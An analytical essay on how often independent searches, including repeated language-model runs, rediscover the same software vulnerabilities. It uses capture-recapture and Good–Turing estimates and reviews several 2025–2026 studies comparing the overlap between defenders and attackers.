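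Bounties and contests strengthen most of these effects. Their rules list which products qualify, so hunters concentrate on the same code. Paying only for the first report rewards speed, which favours bugs that are quick to find. When a programme opens or a contest names its targets, everyone starts on the same unsearched product while the easiest bugs are still there. Contestants also have a reason to keep their finds secret until the event, so the vendor can't fix those bugs sooner.

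Lower pay for duplicates gives hunters some reason to look for bugs that others are less likely to find. On the second day of the automotive contest, one team earned $5,000 for breaking into an Alpine car stereo with new bugs, while others earned $2,500 for duplicates on the same model. A contestant with two working attacks would do better to show the more obscure one. But hunters can't see which bugs others have found, and someone with only an obvious bug will probably still use it.

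### Reconciling duplicates with a 5.7% collision rate

Herr and colleagues disagreed with the RAND study's low collision rates, and the gap between the two sets of estimates is largest over short periods. Herr and colleagues found that 9.5% of Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2% of Android vulnerabilities had been rediscovered within three months of the first report. The collision rate over 90 days in RAND's BUSBY data was 0.87%.

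Part of the gap comes from the date from which rediscovery is measured. Herr and colleagues follow each bug from its first report, so their rates are better compared with the 21% first-year rate for BUSBY's exploits. That is close to Android's 21.9% and about twice Chrome's rate. But most of the vendors' bug hunters had only until the patch came out to find a duplicate, so they still found duplicates faster.

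Visibility explains more of it, especially over 90 days. A vendor sees a second report the day it arrives. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only once it was public, and an outsider who reports a bug privately may wait months for the patch. Fixes took 81 days on average to reach Chromium's stable releases, so a 90-day count would have missed many outsiders' finds. Neither method counts bugs that an attacker finds and keeps secret.

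The bugs and the searchers were different too. BUSBY kept only exploitable flaws, some of them in products that probably few people were searching. Vendors log every valid report, including those of easily found bugs, and nearly 1,300 outsiders reported bugs in Chromium's stable releases alone. Bounty hunters may also be an imperfect guide to what attackers look for. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. These differed significantly from the ones outside hunters reported, both in severity and in the releases they affected. However, the samples are small, and attackers naturally prefer versions that the public uses.

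A made-up example shows how the same hunters can produce both a low collision rate and a high duplicate share. Suppose a program contains 100 shallow bugs and 900 deep ones, and 100 people search it for a year. Each person has a 2% chance of finding any given shallow bug and a 0.05% chance of finding any given deep one. They report everything they find, and the vendor releases all its fixes at the end of the year. The chance that at least one person finds a given bug is:

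Shallow: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 86.7%

Deep: 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

On average, the vendor's records will then look like this:

| | Shallow | Deep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the program | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reports | 200 | 45 | 245 |
| Different bugs reported | 87 | 44 | 131 |
| Duplicate reports | 113 | 1 | 114 |

Duplicates make up 47% of the reports. If an intelligence agency has secretly kept 100 of the deep bugs, the hunters will find about five of them in the year, a collision rate of 4.9%. If about two thirds of the agency's stock were shallow bugs, as in the vendor's records, the hunters would find 59% of it in the year.

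Patching speed matters almost as much. If the vendor released its fixes at the end of every month, hunters would stop reporting those bugs, and duplicates would fall from 47% of reports to about 5%. The agency would still lose about five of its 100 deep bugs. In every version, each hunter has the same chance of finding each bug. Working out that chance from either rate also requires knowing how many people searched, for how long, and which bugs were counted.

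## How to calculate what a second search will find

If we knew the chance that a given search would find each bug in a program, we could use simple arithmetic to calculate how many bugs two searches should both find, and how many a thief should find after defenders have finished. Nobody knows these chances for real software, but made-up values still show what matters in the calculation, and statisticians can estimate some of the answers from the bugs each search finds.

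### Bugs that only the thief finds

A bug's detection probability is the chance that one run of a search finds it, written here as *p* for the defender and *q* for the thief. If neither search affects the other, the probability that the thief finds the bug and the defender misses it is *q* × (1 − *p*). For a bug that the defender finds 90% of the time and the thief 30% of the time, this is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%.

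Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of bugs that only the thief finds:

Thief only = Σ *q*(1 − *p*)

The sign Σ means "add up over every bug in the program". The result is an average over many imagined repetitions of both searches. This average stays correct if finds come in clusters, for example because a run that opens a file tends to find every bug in it, but clusters make any single outcome less predictable. The calculation assumes that everyone has installed fixes for everything the defender found.

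If both sides run the same search, *q* equals *p* and each bug contributes *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.5. Bugs that both sides nearly always find or nearly always miss contribute almost nothing. The bugs that only the thief finds are therefore mostly ones that a search finds about half the time.

### Overlap between two equal searches

Two equal, independent searches both find a given bug with probability *p* × *p*. The expected number of shared finds is therefore Σ *p*², and each side expects to find Σ *p* bugs in total. Dividing one by the other gives the overlap:

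Overlap = Σ *p*² / Σ *p*

Take a program with 100 bugs: 20 easy ones that a run finds 90% of the time, 30 middling ones that it finds 30% of the time, and 50 hard ones that it finds 2% of the time. If the defender and the thief make one run each, the averages are:

| Bugs | Chance per run | Each side finds | Both find | Only the thief finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | 0.9 | 18 | 16.2 | 1.8 |
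| 30 middling | 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 50 hard | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| All 100 | | 28 | 18.9 | 9.1 |

The overlap is 18.9 / 28, or about 68%, even though each run finds only 28% of the bugs. If all 100 bugs had the same 28% chance of being found, each side would still find 28, but the overlap would be only 28%, and the thief would find about 20 bugs that the defender missed. Unequal chances raise the overlap because both sides tend to find the same easy bugs, so a 68% overlap is not evidence that either side has found 68% of the bugs.

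Real bugs do seem to differ this much. Simecek and colleagues report that, in the version of HoF-Bench that first briefs models on the code, all ten models found 21 of the 95 vulnerabilities and none found another 11.

### What more runs change

A search of *n* runs misses a bug only if every run misses it, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the runs are independent. So the chance of finding it at least once is:

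1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Ten runs raise the chance for a middling bug from 30% to 97%, and for a hard one from 2% to 18%. Putting these values into the formulas above in place of *p* and *q* gives the results for longer searches:

| Defender's runs | Thief's runs | Defender finds | Thief finds | Share of thief's finds that the defender also has | Only the thief finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 28 | 68% | 9.1 |
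| 10 | 10 | 58 | 58 | 86% | 8.3 |
| 34 | 34 | 75 | 75 | 83% | 12.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 94% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 58 | 28 | 96% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 28 | 58 | 46% | 31.4 |

When both sides go from one run to ten, the overlap rises from 68% to 86%, but the number of bugs that only the thief has falls only from about nine to about eight. The overlap rises mainly because both sides find twice as many bugs and share most of them. With one run each, most of the bugs that only the thief finds are of middling difficulty and the defender happened to miss them, whereas with ten runs each, nearly all are hard.

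More searching by both sides can even help the thief. At 34 runs each, either side has about an even chance of finding any given hard bug, so the thief finds 12 or 13 that the defender misses. That number falls only when the searches are long enough to find most of the hard bugs, and this invented program has no harder ones.

Running more searches than the thief does help the defender. If the defender runs ten searches and the thief runs one, the thief finds about one bug that the defender missed. With those numbers reversed, the thief finds about 31 such bugs.

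There is a simpler way to see all this. If both sides use the same search and the runs are independent, a thief's run is statistically the same as one more run by the defender. Write *S*(*n*) for the number of different bugs that *n* runs are expected to find. Then a thief who makes *m* runs after the defender has made *n* will find, on average, this many bugs that the defender does not have:

Thief only = *S*(*n* + *m*) − *S*(*n*)

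In the example, ten runs would find 58.3 bugs and 20 would find 66.6, and the difference is the 8.3 in the table. A defender can therefore search again and count the new bugs to estimate how many a thief with the same setup would find. If another ten runs find eight bugs that the first ten missed, a thief making ten runs should expect to find about eight such bugs as well.

### When the two searches differ

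A thief may use different instructions or tools, which would make *q* differ from *p*. The result then depends on whether the same bugs are hard for both sides. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of using several techniques together depends on how good each one is and how much their successes depend on each other.

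Suppose the thief skips the code where the easy bugs are and concentrates on the rest, finding middling bugs 10% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time. One run still finds 28 bugs on average, but a one-run defender also finds only 1.4 of them, which leaves 26.6 that only the thief has, instead of 9.1. Two searches can therefore find the same number of bugs but mostly different ones.

### Estimating how many bugs there are

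Nobody can look up *p* for the bugs in a real program, so researchers have to work backwards from lists of finds. The oldest method comes from wildlife biology. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with a pond. Catch 41 frogs, put a band on each and release them. A week later, catch 62 frogs, of which six turn out to have bands. If the bands are as common in the second catch as in the whole pond, then 6/62 equals 41/*N*, where *N* is the number of frogs:

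*N* = first catch × second catch / frogs caught twice = 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424

A version that corrects for small samples gives 377. The method, called capture-recapture, works just as well in theory for two lists of bugs. Geer wanted to use it to settle whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, a question Bruce Schneier raised in 2014. Fixing one bug makes a product meaningfully safer if it has six, but hardly at all if it has 6,000. Geer knew of nobody who had applied the method to undiscovered zero-days, and suggested hiring three or more teams to attack the same product independently.

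The method assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch. Bugs are not, and this makes the estimate too low. With one run each in the example above, it gives:

28 × 28 / 18.9 ≈ 41

The program has 100 bugs. The two lists share so many finds because both are full of easy bugs, and this overlap makes the formula underestimate how many bugs remain. With ten runs for each list, the estimate rises to 68, which is closer but still about a third too low.

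The estimate can also be too high if the searchers specialise, because they then share few finds. The thief who concentrated on harder code shared 1.4 bugs with the defender, so the formula would give a total of 560. When two copies of one model search in much the same way, the formula seems more likely to underestimate the total.

Geer describes a partial remedy from a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who studied reviewers looking for mistakes in software designs. They advised grouping faults that are about equally easy to find and making a separate estimate for each group. In the example, this works for the easy bugs (18 × 18 / 16.2 = 20) and the medium ones (9 × 9 / 2.7 = 30). It fails for the hard bugs because two single runs share one only about once in 50 attempts, and the rest of the time the formula divides by zero. Vander Wiel and Votta said the method requires more than one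 reviewer to find some of the faults in each group. This is least likely for the hard bugs, which a defender most needs to count.

Better formulas exist, such as the one Chao (1987) proposed in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* for animals that are not equally easy to catch. But *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* shows that populations of very different sizes can produce practically the same data, even in very large samples, so no formula can reliably tell them apart.

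If the program had 10,000 hard bugs instead of 50, and a run had only a 0.01% chance of finding each one, a run would still find one of them on average. After ten runs, a defender would have found 59 bugs in total instead of 58, and could not tell whether the program contained 100 bugs or 10,050. A thief who also made ten runs would find about 11 bugs that the defender had missed, instead of eight. Only a much longer search would distinguish the two programs. A thousand runs would find all the bugs in the program with 100, and about 1,000 of those in the program with 10,050.

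The total number of bugs is very hard to estimate, but a defender worried about a thief with a similar budget may not need to know it, because what the thief will find next depends mostly on bugs only slightly harder to find than those the defender has already found.

### Bugs that turned up only once

A defender's own runs contain information about these bugs. Suppose that ten runs find some bugs many times and others just once. Take away any one run, and the bugs that only it found disappear from the list. Those are the bugs it added to the other nine. In the example, an average of 12 bugs turn up in exactly one of the ten runs, so each run added about 1.2 bugs to the rest. The next run should add about the same:

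New bugs in the next run ≈ bugs found in exactly one run / number of runs = 12 / 10 = 1.2

The true figure in the example is 1.07. The estimate is a little high because it measures what a tenth run adds to nine, and an eleventh run has slightly less left to find. It also estimates how many bugs the defender missed that a thief would find with one run of the same search.

This is the Good–Turing estimator. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) attributes it to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes in the Second World War, which the statistician I. J. Good later described. The estimator doesn't require assumptions about how many bugs exist or how much their chances of being found differ.

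Going further than the next run takes more assumptions. Chao's formula estimates the number of unseen bugs from those found in exactly one run and those found in exactly two:

Unseen bugs ≈ (found once)² / (2 × found twice)

If many bugs have been found once and few have been found twice, many must remain unfound. In the example, about 7.8 bugs are found twice, so the formula gives 12² / (2 × 7.8), or roughly nine unseen bugs, when there are really 42. Böhme describes the formula as a lower bound, and its estimate is accurate only if the rarest bugs are about equally rare. Here most of the bugs found twice are of middling difficulty, which makes the formula underestimate the number of hard ones.

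With that estimate of the unseen bugs, *u*, and the number found once, *s*, another formula in Böhme's survey predicts how many new bugs *m* further runs will find:

New bugs ≈ *u* × [1 − (1 − *s*/(*nu* + *s*))ᵐ]

For ten more runs in the example, it gives about 6.5. The true value is 8.3, so this is too low, but the estimate of the total was much further off. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond a doubling of the sample, and a thief who makes as many runs as the defender is just within that limit.

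### Testing as the discovery of species

Böhme wanted to bring these methods from ecology into a kind of software testing called fuzzing. A program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs, often made by randomly altering sample files, while a monitor checks for crashes. An ecologist in a rainforest collects insects, sorts them into species and wonders how many species he or she hasn't found. In Böhme's version, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a bug or a new path through the code.

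Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives about a seven-in-a-million chance that the next input would reach a new path, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, there were 95 such paths in 124.8 million inputs, and the expected wait for a new one had grown to 15 minutes. AFL had not found any crashes. An input that caused the first crash would have to do something new, so the chance of reaching a new path is a ceiling on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

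As Böhme points out, such a ceiling applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer that produces only valid image files will never find a bug that needs an invalid one, even if the ceiling is low.

The estimates worked well in tests on six programs, in which AFL ran for a combined 8.2 months, but they could also mislead. Discovery sometimes seemed to have levelled off, then suddenly picked up again because the fuzzer had happened to find an input that reached a new part of the program. One of the ten test campaigns on libjpeg-turbo took 65 hours to catch up with the others, so it would have been a mistake to stop it earlier because the curve looked flat.

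*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the approach as independent of the programming language and of the technique that generates the tests, so it is not limited to fuzzing. In principle, a tester could treat runs of a language model as the samples.

### The rising cost of new bugs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used the same model to study the effect of adding machines. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They concluded that finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, but that each additional bug found within the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. In one of their examples, that number doubles with every new bug.

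If each doubling of the search adds the same number of bugs, then *S*(2*n*) − *S*(*n*) is constant. By the formula given earlier, that difference is the number of bugs that a thief with the defender's budget finds and the defender misses. Suppose each doubling adds eight bugs. When both sides have searched long enough to find 80 bugs each, the overlap is 90%, and the thief has eight bugs that the defender missed. To find 160 each, both must search 1,024 times as long. The overlap is then 95%, but the thief still has eight bugs that the defender missed.

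Under the same rule, a thief with a tenth of the defender's budget would find about one bug that the defender missed, and a thief with ten times the budget would find about 28.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding new bugs on 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. They calculate that an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month, and that one with five million would have at most about a 15% chance of finding any. The 15% looks too low. Five bugs from a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 per doubling, and five million is double Google's 2.5 million. If finds are independent, an average of 0.75 means roughly an even chance of finding at least one.

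The evidence for the rule is weaker than the amount of data suggests. Böhme and Falk took campaigns of fixed length and divided the times by two, four, eight and so on, instead of running the experiments on more machines. This assumes that twice the machines do everything twice as fast, and the result about finding known bugs faster follows from that assumption. The result about new bugs rests on real observations of how discovery slows over time, but both of their bug measures count at most one bug per program, because one of the fuzzers stops at its first crash. Evidence about many discoveries in the same program comes only from measures of how much code the fuzzers reached. The pattern mostly held in those measures, though discovery slowed even more than the rule predicts in three of six programs and unexpectedly sped up in one, libxml2.

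The rule also depends on how detection probabilities are distributed. It holds if there are roughly as many bugs with probabilities between 1% and 2% as between 2% and 4%, and the same is true for each further halving. It fails if all bugs are equally hard to find or if only one is left. The example with 100 bugs follows the rule only at first. Going from one run to ten adds 30 bugs and going from ten to 100 adds 35, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only the last seven. Whether defenders can ever run out of bugs to find depends on which pattern real software follows under an AI search.

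### Where language models may break the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that runs are independent. They are independent only in the narrow sense that the model makes fresh random choices each time. Much else stays the same, including the instructions, the tools and the order in which the harness picks files. If the harness never opens a file, every run will miss the bugs in it. A detection probability therefore applies to a whole setup, and a defender who has tried only one setup can't tell whether a missed bug is hard to find or impossible to find with that setup.

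Consider the 30 middling bugs again, which a run finds 30% of the time. Suppose that this is because 30% of possible setups always find a given bug and the other 70% never do. Ten runs with one setup then have the same 30% chance of finding it as one run, instead of 97%. What this does to the thief's share depends on whether the thief's setup is the same:

| Ten runs each, 30 middling bugs | Only the thief finds |
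|---|---|
| Runs are independent | 0.8 |
| Setup decides, and the thief's is chosen independently | 6.3 |
| Setup decides, and the thief uses the defender's | 0 |

If a defender's runs mostly find the same bugs, a thief who searches the same way will find few others, but one who searches differently can still find many. Rerunning the defender's search would not reveal that these bugs remain, because the extra runs would find nothing new.

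Simecek and colleagues tested for dependence in the HoF-Bench results by predicting each model's success on each bug from the model's overall strength and the bug's overall difficulty. Repeated passes by one model on one bug gave more similar results than independent passes with those odds would have, and a statistical model that allowed for this fitted much better. This is weaker evidence of dependence than it appears, because the predicted odds are too low when a model is unusually good at one type of bug. Such a model will find that type of bug pass after pass, even if the passes are independent. The formulas above already allow for this by giving each bug its own chance of being found.

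Detection probabilities may also change during a search. Böhme's methods assume that they stay roughly constant, but even ordinary fuzzers change them by reusing inputs that reached new code. In a small experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 fuzzers that shared such inputs covered far more code than 32 that did not. A harness for a language model can go further by giving later runs a list of what earlier ones found, or by sending each run to a different file, as Carlini and colleagues did. This probably finds more bugs for the money, but few of them turn up twice. The Good–Turing estimate would then be too high, because even a bug that is easy to find may appear only once if later runs are directed elsewhere.

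Better methods can change the odds of finding a bug from one day to the next. Cornelius Aschermann, one of several practitioners whose comments Böhme and Falk published, pointed out that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that an improved fuzzer can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. The same must be true of a better prompt. If only the thief has one, bugs that are hard for the defender to find become moderately hard for the thief.

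The Good–Turing estimator can also be inaccurate when there are few samples. Its mean squared error is below one divided by the number of samples. That is negligible with 125 million inputs, but with ten samples it allows a typical error of up to about 0.3 in the estimated probability. Counting each of a thousand short attempts as a sample would help if the attempts were alike, but they aren't if each starts from a different file.

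Bugs found by fuzzers are also easier to count. A crash is an observable event, and software can sort crashes by where they occur. A language model writes a description, which may be wrong or may describe a known bug in new words. If two descriptions of one bug aren't matched, a bug found twice is counted as two bugs found once. If this happens to three of the example's bugs found in exactly two runs, the count of bugs found once rises from 12 to 18, and the estimate for the next run rises from 1.2 new bugs to 1.8. False reports also raise the estimate, since a mistake made in one run is unlikely to recur in exactly the same form. A defender has to confirm and match the findings before using these formulas.

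## What happens when a model searches the same code again

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran the same model on the same code repeatedly and compared the results. Their tests give rough real-world values for detection probability and overlap, but in most of them the researchers used small programs, told the model which files to read, or counted unconfirmed findings.

### Why identical runs diverge

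Two runs of the same search can examine different parts of a program, because the model samples tokens randomly and each token affects the ones that follow. Runs can also diverge within a single file. A run that uses most of its token budget on one suspicious line may never reach the next function.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, mentions two customers who rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. It also gives an upper limit on the chance that two runs make all the same choices. If a run contains *d* random decisions, each with at most a probability *k* of coming out the same way twice, the limit is *k*ᵈ. With 500 decisions and a *k* of 0.99, that is about 0.7%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, makes each decision a little more predictable. Taking decisions away from the model has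 a much larger effect because it reduces *d*.

Runs that take different routes through the code can still report the same bug. A password written into the source code is easy to notice in almost any reading order, but a run can find a flaw that depends on three distant functions only if it reads all three and connects them. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results in three identical attempts to find known flaws in web plugins, although Google's Gemini came close.

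### A hundred runs on one bug

In an early measurement, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, 2025). He already knew of one flaw there, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, told it to look for this type of flaw, and ran the same request 100 times.

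o3 found the bug in eight of 100 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. At 8% per run, a 90% chance of finding it would take 28 runs. Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines, including the same faulty code, and o3 found the bug in one run out of 100. One success is too few to establish the true rate, but if it is 1%, a 90% chance would take about 230 runs.

The larger test also found a similar flaw in the code that logs users off. Heelan had not known about this flaw, which became CVE-2025-37899. A defender who had run this search once would very probably have missed the known bug. Even if a defender and a thief each made 100 runs, a bug with a 1% chance of being found in each run would have a 23% chance of being found only by the thief.

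The reports also varied in quality. Heelan's proposed fix for the known bug was inadequate because two connections can share one session. Some of o3's reports contained the same mistake, while others correctly described the fix as insufficient. A defender who relied on a mistaken report could release a patch that left the bug exploitable, while a thief running the same model might get one of the better reports.

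### Which findings recur

Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner called Snyk Code, tested repeatability on more types of flaw. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran Snyk Code and five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications. Each of the six scanned every application five times, for a total of 300 scans.

The reference findings were Snyk Code's own 44, so its perfect score shows only that it gave the same results every time. The Claude models made 158 matches to these findings, counting each configuration separately, and 134 of the matches (85%) recurred in all five runs. The models also reported 161 findings outside the reference set, of which 80 appeared in just one run and only 22 in all five.

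Based on these counts, if a defender and a thief each made one run with the same configuration, about 46% of the thief's extra findings would be new to the defender, compared with at most 5% of the thief's matched findings.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast. A finding matched the key if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file, but two extra findings counted as the same only if they agreed on type, file and line. A model that reported the same type of vulnerability at a different line on each run could therefore score as perfectly consistent if the finding matched the key and completely inconsistent if it didn't.

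Consistent findings can also be wrong. All 25 model runs on one application reported SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The application's database function only printed the query, so there was nothing to attack. All 25 runs on another application also reported SQL injection that wasn't in the key, but this was probably a real flaw that Snyk Code had missed.

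Models could also be consistent in what they missed. On the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score in all five runs and missed every path-traversal flaw in the answer key. These flaws let an attacker trick a program into opening files outside the intended folder. A thief who copied this search exactly would probably miss them too, but anyone who ran Snyk Code would find them.

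A successor benchmark used 108 vulnerabilities that its makers had confirmed with working exploits. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), who all work for Snyk, generally required a finding to locate, to within two lines, both where the attacker's input entered and where it did damage. Snyk Code found 89 of the 108 and Claude Opus 5 found 85, but together they found 101. Each tool ran only once per application, so the test doesn't measure repeatability. The results suggest that a defender who adds a conventional scanner can remove bugs that one run of the model missed and a thief's run might find.

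### What a second search adds

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that uses rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to pick out suspicious places in a program, then has GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each one. The researchers scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. Every scan gave the model the same 8,115 places in the same batches, so only its verdicts could differ.

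Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the lists differed. Together, the scans reported 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. Other tools with steady totals could also report different findings each time. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs with a fixed audit plan each confirmed seven or eight vulnerabilities in the AI coding assistant Aider, but not necessarily the same ones.

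In the Pillow scans, 93% of the places received the same verdict all ten times. The verdicts that changed tended to change together within a batch, which suggests that one line of reasoning often determined the verdicts for the whole batch.

Treating some of the scans as the defender's and others as the thief's gives these averages:

| Scans by each side | Each side finds | Both find | Only the thief finds | Overlap |
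|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 102 | 32 | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 173 | 35 | 83% |
| 10 (estimated) | 243 | 208 | 35 | 86% |

The last row relies on the researchers' estimate that this setup could eventually report about 302 findings. As in the invented program with 100 bugs, more scanning by both sides raises the overlap without reducing the number of findings that only the thief has. But if the defender scanned ten times and the thief once, the defender would miss only five or six of the thief's findings.

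The findings are the model's verdicts, though, not confirmed vulnerabilities. When the researchers used the scanner on 14 other projects and tested 2,125 of its findings by running the code, they rejected about half. In the Pillow scans, 73% of the findings that rested on several of the model's judgements appeared in all ten scans, compared with 16% of those that rested on one. False alarms are probably more common among findings that appear in only some scans. If so, the thief's 35 would include fewer real bugs than 35 stable findings would.

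Rescanning did little to find vulnerabilities that the scanner's rules and filters excluded before the model saw any code. People later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, and the scanner had excluded 16 of them. The other five were among the 8,115 places that the model judged. A typical scan found one of those five, and the ten scans together found four. A thief using the same scanner would also miss the 16 excluded vulnerabilities, but a thief with different rules might find them.

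*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports a search for vulnerabilities in a real program that passes requests to language models. The program's flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised them from advisories. The researchers ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software twice, then reviewed the findings to confirm which were real, using working demonstrations where feasible.

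Agreement between two runs, measured by the Jaccard index (shared finds divided by all distinct finds across both lists), ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. For two lists of equal length, this means that between 52% and 91% of the finds on one list are also on the other. The most productive model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, found an average of 121 vulnerabilities per run and 160 distinct ones across two runs. About 82 were therefore on both lists, or 68% of an average run's finds. If the two runs had belonged to a defender and a thief, each would have had about 39 confirmed vulnerabilities that the other lacked.

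Results were similar for older and smaller models on HoF-Bench, a set of 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's tool had found first. Simecek and colleagues supplied the vulnerable files, which had a median length of 911 lines per task, so the models didn't have to search whole codebases. On average, one pass found 68% of the vulnerabilities that a model found in four, and 62% of those that a model found at all turned up in only some of its passes. Four passes found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities per model than one pass did, so a defender who stopped after one pass would leave that many for a thief to find in three passes with the same model.

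The limit of five reported findings per pass may explain part of the difference between the searches. If a file contained eight suspicious places, the model could find all eight in both passes and still report different lists.

Difficulty depended heavily on the programming language. After four passes with a briefing on the code, the median model had found 81% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C. Many operating systems and encryption libraries are written largely in C, so a thief's extra runs may find the most new bugs in some of the most important software. The benchmark probably makes all three languages look easier than they are, since it includes only bugs that an AI tool had already found.

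### Another run or another model

A defender with money for four passes could run one model four times or four models once each. In HoF-Bench, four passes by the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the four leading models found a combined 68 on average. The four models missed some, but not all, of the same vulnerabilities. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70, at about half the cost of the four Luna passes.

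The advantage of a mixture was small with four passes, but Galea Curmi and Wilde's results from searching a real program also favoured one. The 24 configurations they used together found 265 vulnerabilities. No configuration found more than 160 in two runs, and 38 of the 265 were found by only one model.

In the Pillow experiment, changing the model made much less difference. A single GPT-5-mini scan found 78% of what the larger GPT-5.5 reported, about the same overlap as between two GPT-5-mini scans. Together, ten GPT-5-mini scans found between 97% and 99% of what each of three other OpenAI models reported. This is probably because the scanner had already chosen which places in the code the models would judge, so they had fewer ways to differ.

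Searching with several models helps a defender who expects a thief to use a stolen model, because the other models may find bugs that the stolen one would find only on a later run. The thief can also use several models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download. A defender who searches only with the best restricted model may therefore miss bugs that a cheap public model can find.

### Six bugs linked to Mythos Preview

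*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether other models could find six bugs that Anthropic had linked, some by inference, to Mythos Preview. The bugs were in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the video library FFmpeg. Each model got three attempts per bug, with the vulnerable file and tools for reading code but no description of the flaw.

| Bug | GPT-5.5 | "Claude Opus 4.7" | Kimi K2 |
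|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD remote login code | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, JPEG-XS video | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The other four | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 5 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The Claude result may come from a much older model than the one the paper names. The paper lists the model as Opus 4.7, but the identifier in its methods, claude-opus-4-20250514, is for Claude Opus 4 from May 2025.

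The models usually failed by settling early on a different flaw in the same file. On the OpenBSD task, for example, they suspected the handling of urgent data or badly formed options instead of the missing check on acknowledged ranges. Each worker could submit only one finding, so a worker that chose a plausible alternative could not also report the target. Some of the alternatives passed an automated check and may have been real bugs. While working on the JPEG-XS task, GPT-5.5 also found one of the other FFmpeg bugs, which is in the same file, and the main score counted that attempt as a failure.

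If two parties used GPT-5.5 in this way, both would probably find the FreeBSD bug, but they might not both find the JPEG-XS bug. If each attempt has a two-thirds chance of detecting the JPEG-XS bug, there is a 22% chance that a thief's single attempt finds it and a defender's misses it.

Three failed attempts are weak evidence about the other bugs. A model that finds a bug in half of its attempts will still fail three times in a row one time in eight. If it finds the bug in one attempt out of 20, it will fail all three times 86% of the time. Anthropic made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD. A bug that turns up once in a thousand attempts would almost never appear in three attempts, but a thief with Anthropic's budget could make another thousand and would have about a 63% chance of finding it again.

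### The dispute over known bugs

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE's founder, Fort, argued that small public models could already do much of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he showed eight models the faulty FreeBSD function and explained where its data came from. All eight found the overflow. One small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, also worked out most of the OpenBSD bug when given the relevant code. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model.

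Ten days later, the code-scanning company Semgrep objected that finding a bug is much harder than recognising it once someone has pointed to it. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) ran five models eight times each on the same two bugs, first giving them the whole file and then only the faulty function.

Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in two of eight runs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but only after naming something else as its main finding. When Semgrep gave the models only the function, both succeeded in all eight runs. The OpenBSD bug remained difficult even then, and Opus 4.6 identified all three of its parts only once.

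Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, make the same objection in terms of cost. A model may recognise a bug once it has the right files and assumptions, yet need many failed runs to find them. They propose measuring how long a search takes to produce its first useful finding at a given budget. They also note that building knowledge of a type of bug into a harness can make the model look more capable while narrowing what the whole system can discover.

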